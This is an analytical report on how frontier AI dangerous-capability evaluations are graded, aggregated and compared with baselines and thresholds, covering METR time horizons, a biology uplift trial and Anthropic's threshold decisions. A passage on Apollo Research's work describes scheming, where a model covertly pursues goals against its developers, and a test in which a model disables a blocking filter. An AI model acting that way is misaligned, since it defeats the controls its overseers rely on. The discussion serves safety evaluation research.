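The reviewers noticed problems that a rubric could easily miss. The model often identified a scientific flaw in a request and carried it out anyway. It tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it underestimated how errors add up over a long project. A plan with these faults could still earn most of the points, because a rubric scores each part separately. Experts can also recognise a dangerous idea that nobody thought to put in the rubric.

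Experts' overall judgements can also raise concern about a model. In one exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, three generalist biologists and three specialists in the field or a related one each worked with an expert in using language models. Independent experts judged that, with help from Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams. Anthropic counted this among its strongest evidence that the model might have crossed the threshold.

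The system card nevertheless concluded that the model fell short, mainly because its original ideas were weak and its strategic judgement poor, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Outsiders have little means of checking that conclusion. They could recalculate a rubric score under different weights, but the system card gives no rule for how much poor strategic judgement should count against the generalists' success. Another team could weigh the same reports differently and reach the opposite verdict without making an identifiable mistake.

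Some judgements were also less independent than others, because the specialists who guided the model in writing catastrophic scenarios graded the feasibility of those scenarios themselves. They might have overrated their own plans, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Elsewhere, graders might mark a plan down if they know it came from a model they expect to fall short.

Evaluators can keep overall verdicts and make them easier to check. Several experts who don't know who wrote a plan could each record a verdict and their reasons before seeing the rubric score or one another's views. If the evaluators published every verdict, readers could see whether the conclusion had wide support or depended on one or two experts.

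## Combining attempts and tasks into one number

After grading, evaluators have results for several attempts at each of many tasks. They often reduce these to one number in a system card by combining the attempts at each task and then combining the tasks. Several ways of doing each step are defensible.

### Several attempts at one task

The usual summary is the average success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. Evaluators can also report the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k tries, or the chance that it succeeds every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, these are

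P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(success every time) = pᵏ

A model with a 10% success rate fails each attempt 90% of the time. It fails ten in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it has a 65% chance of at least one success.

| Success rate per attempt | At least once in ten tries | All ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 35% |

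When a model can submit several answers in one run, evaluators must also decide which one counts. The first answer shows what the model does without a second chance, and the last is the one it settled on. Counting the best answer, as McFadyen and colleagues did in their study of token budgets, assumes someone can tell which is best.

The right summary depends on the threat. If an attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, where k is the number the attacker can make. If the attacker can't tell, the average success rate is a better guide. If defenders would notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out, only the first attempt matters. If a single failure would ruin the plan, for example because a model acting on its own would be caught at its first mistake, the relevant figure is the chance of succeeding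 every time. Thomas Kwa, who helped create METR's time-horizon method, notes in a list of its limitations (METR, 2026) that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors are costly and hard to spot.

The formula for the chance of at least one success applies to a single task, and evaluators who put an average over many tasks into it can get a badly wrong answer. Suppose a model always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine. Its average success rate is 10%, but after ten tries at every task it has still solved only 10% of them, not the 65% you would get by putting that average into the formula.

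Real results are partly like this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed third half the time, its average is 50%, and the formula predicts that it would solve 98% of the tasks at least once in six tries. The true figure would be about 66%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

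Evaluators can avoid this mistake by estimating the chance of success on each task separately and then averaging. But a few runs give a poor estimate for any one task. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a task will fail all six runs out of six about 53% of the time. The evaluator would then record a zero for a task that an attacker with 50 tries would almost certainly complete.

### From tasks to a score

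The simplest way to combine tasks is to give each one the same weight, but suites often contain groups of similar tasks. Suppose a suite has 16 variations on one puzzle, all of which a model solves, and four unrelated tasks, all of which it fails. The model scores 80% if each task has equal weight and 20% if each group does, with each unrelated task counted as its own group. METR uses a compromise in which each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of the size of its group, which gives a score of 50% here. The choice matters much less in METR's own suite, where Alexander Barry, who reviewed the time-horizon statistics for METR (2026), found that dropping these weights changed the results by less than 10%.

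Evaluators may also drop saturated tasks, which every recent model solves. If 50 of 100 tasks are saturated and a new model solves 80, dropping the saturated tasks lowers its score from 80% to 60%. Dropping them makes it easier to tell strong models apart, but a 70% threshold that the developer set for the full suite no longer marks the same level of ability. Evaluators can instead report the hardest task a model solved, which easy tasks don't affect. This is useful for showing that a dangerous ability exists, though the result can depend on a single lucky run or a leaked answer.

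Averages within a domain can hide the most important result. The table shows invented scores for two models on five skills used in cyberattacks.

| Skill | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 45% | 30% |
| Writing exploits | 45% | 90% |
| Moving through a network | 45% | 35% |
| Avoiding detection | 45% | 30% |
| Extracting data | 45% | 40% |
| Average | 45% | 45% |

If a developer's threshold is an average of 50%, both models pass as safe. But a criminal group that can do everything except write exploits would get far more help from Model B. For an attacker with no skills, who needs the model to do every step, the lowest score may matter more than the highest.

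### METR's time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is a complete method for turning a grid of results into one number, and its statistics are unusually open to inspection. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a very slow tester than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the 228 tasks, it had no usable timings and relied on an estimate. The model then attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Some tasks have a continuous score, which METR converts to a success or a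 failure using a cut-off based on human performance, so partial progress usually counts as failure.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and the fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the model's results. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve gives p = 80%, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

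Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. A reader who saw only one of these figures would get a very different idea of the tasks the model can handle depending on which one it was.

METR computes the confidence interval with a method called the bootstrap. It draws a new set of task groups at random from the existing ones, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the tasks within each group and the runs within each task, then fits the curve again. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval.

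The 80% and 50% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so one is not a separate check on the other. Kwa points out that a model's 80% horizon can go down when the model improves on tasks it usually fails, because the curve becomes shallower.

The curve can also fit poorly where there are few tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, the blogger shash42 noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of the six lasting two to four. A curve with the published horizons gives roughly 40% and 25% for these ranges. The post also points out that leading models' horizons were between one and four hours for most of 2025, and that only 14 tasks had lengths in that range. The topics were public, so a developer could have trained on similar tasks, even unintentionally.

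A METR employee replied that horizons still grow exponentially when other curves are fitted, so the choice of a logistic curve doesn't create the trend. That is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't make the estimate of any one model's horizon more precise.

### The top of the range

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first*. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite had an estimated length of 16 hours or more. When METR added the result to its website in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

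To find the length at which a model fails half the time, evaluators need plenty of tasks that it fails. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 55 hours is an extrapolation. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That upper limit is higher than Mythos Preview's, although Mythos Preview has the longer estimated horizon. At this range the upper limits are very weak evidence of what a model can't do, which is what a rule-out needs to establish. The lower limits are more useful because they at least show that both models can do substantial work.

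A few tasks can change the estimate substantially. When Barry left out the tasks that METR had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed five machine-learning research tasks on which it had scored highly. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry thinks the scores are probably genuine. Even so, using only private tasks would have been reasonable.

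Short tasks can also distort the result. When Barry altered Opus 4.6's data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. On the logistic curve, success on very short tasks is almost certain, so a few careless failures make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. An evaluator who removed some of those failures as grading errors would therefore make the model look less capable.

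The April 2026 post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the intervals are too wide to separate models that users can easily tell apart. It notes that 82 of the tasks take people less than four minutes, and that Opus 4.6's 98% success rate on them reveals almost nothing about its limits. A METR researcher agreed that the model's real horizon was beyond what the suite could accurately measure, but said the wide intervals exaggerate the uncertainty about which of two models is better. Both models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises both scores.

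In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin also objects to the inputs, calling the tasks contrived and the human testers a small and biased sample. His criticism of the testers matters most for long tasks, though the bigger problem there is a lack of testers. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

METR has been open about these problems. When Claude Opus 4.5's published horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, Kwa wrote that the true figure could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours. When readers got excited about Opus 4.6, METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted by Understanding AI).

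### What the error bars leave out

The bootstrap shows how much a result might have changed if METR had drawn other tasks of the same kind and made other runs. It does not vary the method. METR calculated its interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, using one way of scoring cheating. The table shows how some other changes to the method would affect recent models' 50% horizons. The last row comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), and the others come from Barry's review.

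| Change in method | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Correct a mistake in fitting the curve | Down by up to 20% |
| Use a different reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Down by 10–15% |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | Down by about 30%, but possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Take account of people's failed attempts | Up by 28–47% |

METR made the correction in the first row in March 2026. The adjustment for human times matters because people take very different amounts of time on the same task. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded task lengths in a noisy set are also likely to be overestimates.

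Barry found that reasonable changes generally left the estimate inside METR's interval, and considers the mix of tasks a larger source of uncertainty. But several changes together can move the estimate outside it. Using only private tasks, fitting a curve that allows for occasional careless failures, and adjusting for errors in the human times gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes, just below the interval's lower limit of 5.3 hours. Barry warns against relying on the adjusted figures, which are very uncertain. Still, an analyst who wanted a reassuring number could defend each of the three choices.

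Changing only the curve that relates difficulty to human time can move a model's estimated horizon outside METR's 95% interval. When Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty rise unevenly with human time, this happened for some older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, while the estimates for the strongest models barely changed. They also found that tasks of 2 minutes are about as hard for AI models as tasks of 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

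The bootstrap also treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger population, which they are not. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's horizon fell by 57%, to just below its old interval. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty.

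The growth trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler found that the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that makes every horizon 30% too long leaves the growth rate unchanged. The new tasks, however, shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Forecasts are less certain than the past trend. Jonas Moss showed in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that four reasonable statistical models fit the data equally well but give sharply different forecasts. A 30% error could also change the verdict on whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because that depends on the model's own level rather than the growth rate.

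METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The longer tasks should help at the top of the range, but the open-ended ones make a single average harder to interpret. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon pooled across coding and research judgement would hide that weakness, much as Model B's average hides its skill at writing exploits.

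## What the score is compared with

Once evaluators have reduced a model's results to a number, they must choose a baseline. Suppose a model correctly answers 55% of questions about rescuing failed virology experiments. The table gives invented scores for five common baselines.

| Baseline | Score | Question it answers | How the model's 55% looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 70% | Could the model replace an expert? | Safe, because it falls well short |
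| Novices with internet access | 25% | Does the model offer anything they couldn't find themselves? | Alarming, because it more than doubles their score |
| The developer's previous model | 52% | Has the risk changed since the last release? | Safe, because it is only 3 points higher |
| The trend across earlier models | 45% | Is this result a surprise? | Alarming, because progress is ahead of schedule |
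| A rival's model, already on sale | 54% | Does releasing this model make a difference? | Safe, because people can already get nearly the same help |

All five comparisons are correct, and a developer that reports only some of them can make the model look either safe or alarming.

A model may help a novice long before it matches a virologist, so comparing it with experts can be too reassuring. Comparing it with novices can be too alarming, because a novice who uses the model may ask the wrong questions or misapply the answers, and so score well below 55%. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want uplift studies to test the model alone, people using the model, and people using ordinary tools such as web search.

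### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends measuring it separately for novices, experts, organisations and states, because they start with different skills and equipment. The same model can add different amounts of risk for each group. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell below the company's higher biological threshold but could, without safeguards, "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

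People can increasingly use other AI models already, so a new model can be compared with either no AI or existing models. If novices succeed at a task 10% of the time without AI, 20% with existing models and 25% with the new one, the new model multiplies their success rate by 2.5 compared with no AI and by 1.25 compared with existing models. The smaller figure is the right one for deciding whether to release the model, provided that the existing models will stay available and are no better protected against misuse. But if every developer uses its rivals' models as the baseline, each release can look harmless while novices become steadily more capable.

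Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. This ratio can be a poor guide to harm. Among 100 would-be attackers, a rise from 1% to 5% is a fivefold uplift that adds four successes, while a rise from 40% to 60% is only a 1.5-fold uplift but adds 20. If people succeed only with the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability, though in a small study a single lucky success could produce the same result.

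### Choosing the people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a way to track AI's general abilities, recommends comparing models with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The adults and the models would get the same instructions and tools. This baseline suits that purpose, but a typical adult is a poor substitute for a virologist or an attacker who has spent months studying the subject.

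To set an expert baseline, evaluators must decide whether an expert is anyone with a biology doctorate or only someone who has worked with the virus in question. They must also choose how to summarize the experts' scores. If five experts score 45%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 90%, their average is 60% and their median is 55%. A model that scores 58% is below the average but better than three of the five. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 38% to 82%, so the comparison gives little evidence of whether the model is better or worse than the average expert in general.

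A baseline set by the best expert tends to rise as more experts are tested. If experts average 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of five will typically score about 77% and the best of 50 about 94%. A developer that promises to act when a model beats the best expert could delay acting just by recruiting more experts.

Human baseline scores also depend on time, tools and pay. Experts who have an hour per question and can't consult colleagues will do worse than they would at work, which makes the model look more capable. People on a flat hourly rate may give up sooner than people who earn a bonus for success. Identical conditions for people and models don't fully solve this, because a model can read thousands of pages in the time a person takes to read ten.

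*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how the evaluators recruited them and what resources they could use. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and give another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do real laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts.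 They worked alone, with goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

The five tasks used harmless materials to model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three.

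For each outcome, the table gives the risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The p-values are one-sided, so they test only whether the AI group did better.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.759 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | 0.059 |
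| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | 0.752 |
| Producing a virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | 0.290 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the result for growing cells depends on which participants are counted. Among all participants, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a p-value of 0.025. Hong and colleagues had planned both analyses and made the one with all participants primary. A researcher who chose the primary analysis after seeing the data could have reported either result.

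Other analyses suggest a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02). Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group had reached the step. They then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

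After the laboratory work ended, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original target, because they had supplied too little DNA for the original to be realistic. They did this before the analysts learned which participants had used AI, so the analysts could not have chosen the new target to favour one group.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

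The trial's main result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters, leaving it unchanged, or multiplying it by 2.6. This range is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the low rate they saw, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, so it would have missed a real effect of that size nearly two times in three. It would have needed roughly 550 people in each group to reach the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

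Vaccaro and colleagues recommend following up a non-significant result with an equivalence test. Researchers first state the smallest effect that would matter, and can claim safety only if the data rule out an effect that large. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of an uplift that would matter. The Hong trial rules out a ratio that large, since its interval for the main outcome ends at 2.62, but it is inconclusive if a doubling would matter. A developer could therefore call the same nine successes reassuring or uninformative, depending on the limit it chose, and the trial's data do not determine which limit is right.

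The trial supports different readings partly because it contains so many results. CSIS cites the lack of a significant effect on completing the whole process and contrasts it with an earlier study of written work. In that study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. On this view, strong results on paper don't carry over to the laboratory, and physical barriers still offer protection. (Odds also make an effect sound larger. If 30% of the people without AI could write a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean 67% with AI, or just over twice as many.)

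A more worried reader can point to the faster progress and signs that participants used the models poorly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

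The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make complete novices several times more likely to finish this work, but only weak evidence that they did not double the likelihood. It provides little evidence about current models or more experienced users. It also left out steps a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

### Comparison with the previous model

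Large human trials take months, so developers often compare a new model with one they have already assessed. Small gains can then add up unnoticed. If each of ten releases improves on the last score by a relative 5%, the score rises by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), for example from 40% to 65%. If the danger threshold is 60%, the ninth release crosses it, although no release gained more than about 3 points on its predecessor. With 100 tasks per evaluation, a 3-point gain would rarely be statistically significant, so the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" nearly every time.

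Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, relies partly on comparison with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 in biology and chemistry, and that it kept several of the weaknesses that had put the earlier model below the higher threshold. In AI research, it was "at or slightly above" Mythos 5.1. One such step is no cause for alarm, but the same wording could describe every step in a long series, even if the steps added up to a large change.

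The system card also includes evidence that doesn't depend on the earlier model. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of its development work in a sustained way, and the company said the results of external testing were consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026), which tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 business days, considered whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, but noted that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

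Comparison with a stronger model avoids the problem of accumulating gains. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 5 below its AI research threshold because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. If Mythos 5 is below the threshold and the evaluations cover the relevant skills, Sonnet 5 must be below it too, as must any number of weaker models. The argument is less secure when a model is weaker on most tests but not all. According to Anthropic (2026), the small model Haiku 5.5 was better than Mythos 5.1 at predicting some properties of RNA sequences, though it struggled to use the predictions to design new sequences. Anthropic had tested Haiku 5.5's biological abilities only with automated tests because it was not among the most capable models.

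These comparisons can also form a chain. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 had not reached its higher thresholds, "so the same conclusion applies to Sonnet 5.5". The biological verdict for Opus 5.5 relied partly on the verdict for Mythos 5.1, which was uncertain. If the Mythos 5.1 verdict was wrong, the later two may be too, so the three favourable verdicts are not independent evidence.

### Comparison with the trend

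METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max calls the model a "low-risk incremental improvement". Its 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR considered on trend. The result was consistent with both trends METR could have used, a doubling every seven months and a more recent doubling every four. But extended a year from GPT-5's horizon, the slower trend reaches about 7.5 hours and the faster one about 18, so an analyst could call a 12-hour model either ahead of the trend or behind it.

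A model that is on trend can still be unsafe, because the trend itself can cross a danger threshold. To address this, METR projected the trend forward and compared it with a fixed level of ability. It estimated that OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and judged that even 20 hours would be too little for the catastrophic risks it was considering. It warned that a break in the trend could invalidate the forecast.

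METR's March 2026 estimate of the time horizon for Anthropic's Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. This shows how soon a limit based on one company's past progress can stop describing the most capable models. It doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because the forecast covered only OpenAI's models and METR had since switched to a task suite that gave some models longer horizons.

### What earlier assessments contribute

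Developers have good reasons to use earlier assessments. After months of public use, they know things about a model that no pre-release test could have shown. Comparing a model with its predecessor also cancels out errors that affect both equally. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, the time horizons of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5 both rose by about 28%, so the gap between them stayed about the same in percentage terms. A full uplift trial for every release would be impractical, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift. Researchers could then estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and run new trials as spot checks or when the estimated uplift is too high.

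To keep these advantages without letting small gains accumulate unnoticed, a developer could compare each release with the last model that had a full assessment, rather than with the most recent model. It would repeat the full assessment once the total gain passed a limit set in advance. If each release gained 5% over the previous one and the limit were 20%, the fourth release would trigger a new assessment.

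## What counts as crossing a threshold

A baseline shows how a model compares with people or other models, but the developer must still decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold. People use the word "threshold" for three things: a description of a dangerous ability, a test score used as a proxy for that ability, and the point at which a developer acts.

Anthropic's policy on biological and chemical weapons involves all three, and each leaves room for choice. The lower threshold, CB-1, describes a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher one, CB-2, describes a model that can stand in for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. To judge whether a model fits either description, the company compares its scores with numerical benchmarks, such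 as 0.80 on two long virology tasks. It can then respond with filters, limits on who may use the model, or stronger protection against theft.

### The description

In 2026 Anthropic reworded its higher threshold. It used to cover a model that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic called the change a clarification, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an "updated threshold".

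The wording matters for Claude Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, which comes close to the older description, but placed it below the threshold because it did not think the model could replace the experts. The new wording also leaves out some dangerous kinds of help. For example, a model could make an existing team of weapons experts five times faster without replacing anyone. Mowshowitz objects to the change for this reason in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

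The new description is easier to test. Even a good textbook "helps" an attacker, whereas evaluators can test whether a model substitutes for specialists by giving it to generalists and comparing their work with specialists' work. But Anthropic introduced the new wording shortly before it published its verdict on Mythos 5, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone had already seen the model's results when the wording changed.

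### The score

Evaluators can check how well one test stands in for another if they have results from both. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) describes such a check for scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In May 2024, Apollo built "precursor" tests of two skills it thought scheming requires: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know. In one test, the model had to write an email containing a word that a filter blocked, so it first had to notice the filter and change it. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself. It later ran 22 models on both sets, 100 times per test, at three levels of difficulty.

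The precursor scores predicted the scheming scores only weakly to moderately. The easy versions of the precursor tests, which gave the model detailed hints, were somewhat useful, but the hard versions were uninformative or misleading. Success on these often depended on a single unexpected insight, such as realising that something was altering the model's output, so even very capable models could score zero. Apollo also looked for a precursor cut-off that would have reliably predicted a high scheming score. The cut-offs that missed few models were often trivial, such as those that counted only scheming scores above 0.85 as high.

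Apollo Research considers this kind of prediction far too unreliable for high-stakes decisions. The study is small, and its scheming tests are an imperfect target for prediction because they partly measure whether a model is inclined to scheme, not just whether it can. Apollo recommends testing the dangerous ability directly where possible. Nobody can do that for biological weapons, so evaluators must rely on stand-in tests that they cannot check against direct ones.

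Anthropic uses two automated tests for its higher biological threshold, both developed with Dyno Therapeutics. In the first, the model uses measurements of some RNA sequences to predict the measurements of others and to design new sequences. Anthropic considers the result notable if the model's average score beats the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people, and more notable if it beats the best of them. In the second, the model predicts which altered virus shells will assemble correctly, and Anthropic compares its score with that of an existing protein model.

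Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 has passed the virus-shell benchmark, so passing it doesn't distinguish a model near the threshold from one far below. Anthropic calls each test an "early indicator, necessary but insufficient" of the ability to do such work. On this view, a low score is a reason to think a model is safe, but a high score alone doesn't show that it has crossed the threshold.

Thresholds can also change between models. Anthropic tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses but get past DNA suppliers' screening. In June, a model reached "high concern" if it evaded every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. In September, it had to do so for all ten, and even "low concern" required some success with each. A model that evaded every method for nine pathogens but had no success with the tenth would be of high concern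 by the June definition but would not reach low concern by the September one.

The September system card explains a change to another virology test but doesn't explain this one. Anthropic may simply have corrected a mistake, because the June definitions allowed a model to reach high concern without reaching low concern. The change probably had no effect on Mythos 5.1, which met all the criteria for only one pathogen. Anthropic now plans to retire the test, partly because the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept others that wouldn't.

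### The burden of proof

Suppose the threshold is a true pass rate of 60%, and a model solves 55 of 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the model's true pass rate runs from about 45% to 65%. Because this interval includes 60%, the result does not show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

If the interval runs from L to U and the threshold is T, there are three possible results:

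- The evaluation shows the model to be above the threshold if L > T.
- It shows the model to be below the threshold if U < T.
- It shows neither if the interval includes T.

A developer can say a model is "not shown to be above" the threshold whenever the interval includes the threshold, but can rule out that it is above only if the whole interval lies below the threshold. The table gives the number of tasks a model would have to solve for each result if the threshold is 60%. It uses the simple standard error formula and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side.

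| Tasks in the evaluation | Shown to be below | Neither | Shown to be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 or fewer | 8 to 15 | 16 or more |
| 100 | 50 or fewer | 51 to 69 | 70 or more |
| 400 | 220 or fewer | 221 to 258 | 259 or more |

A model could solve 15 of 20 tasks (75%), and the developer could still truthfully say that the evaluation had not shown it to be above the threshold. A developer who instead has to show that the model is below the threshold has an incentive to run a larger evaluation, because more tasks make this easier to show if the model really is below it.

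These intervals account only for chance. If an attacker with a better scaffold could raise the model's pass rate by 10 points, the developer would need an upper bound below 50%, which on 100 tasks would require that the model solve no more than 40.

A recent dispute about AI research depends on the same distinction. One sign that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the pace of the company's progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. If METR's speedup and Anthropic's pace of progress are the same measure, the estimate does not show that the pace has doubled, but it comes nowhere near ruling that out. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed.

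When the evidence doesn't show whether a model is above or below a threshold, the verdict depends on the default. For the lower biological threshold, Anthropic said that Mythos 5's results would lead it to treat the model as above "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", so uncertainty favored a verdict of above. For the higher threshold, Anthropic thought the model was "near the border" but still concluded that it did not cross. Anthropic says it ruled out a crossing, but the uncertainty it describes better fits a verdict of "not shown to be above".

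Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less weight on yes-or-no verdicts about whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card. This is sensible in one respect, because a model just below a threshold is about as dangerous as one just above it. But overall assessments are harder for outsiders to check.

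### Combining several kinds of evidence

The results of an evaluation suite seldom all agree. A developer could treat a model as dangerous only if every indicator is high, or if any one of them is, or it could ask experts to weigh them all. Suppose each of five tests flags a dangerous model 80% of the time and a safe model 20% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule for treating a model as dangerous | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
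|---|---|---|
| All five tests must flag it | 67% | 0.03% |
| At least three must flag it | 6% | 6% |
| One is enough | 0.03% | 67% |

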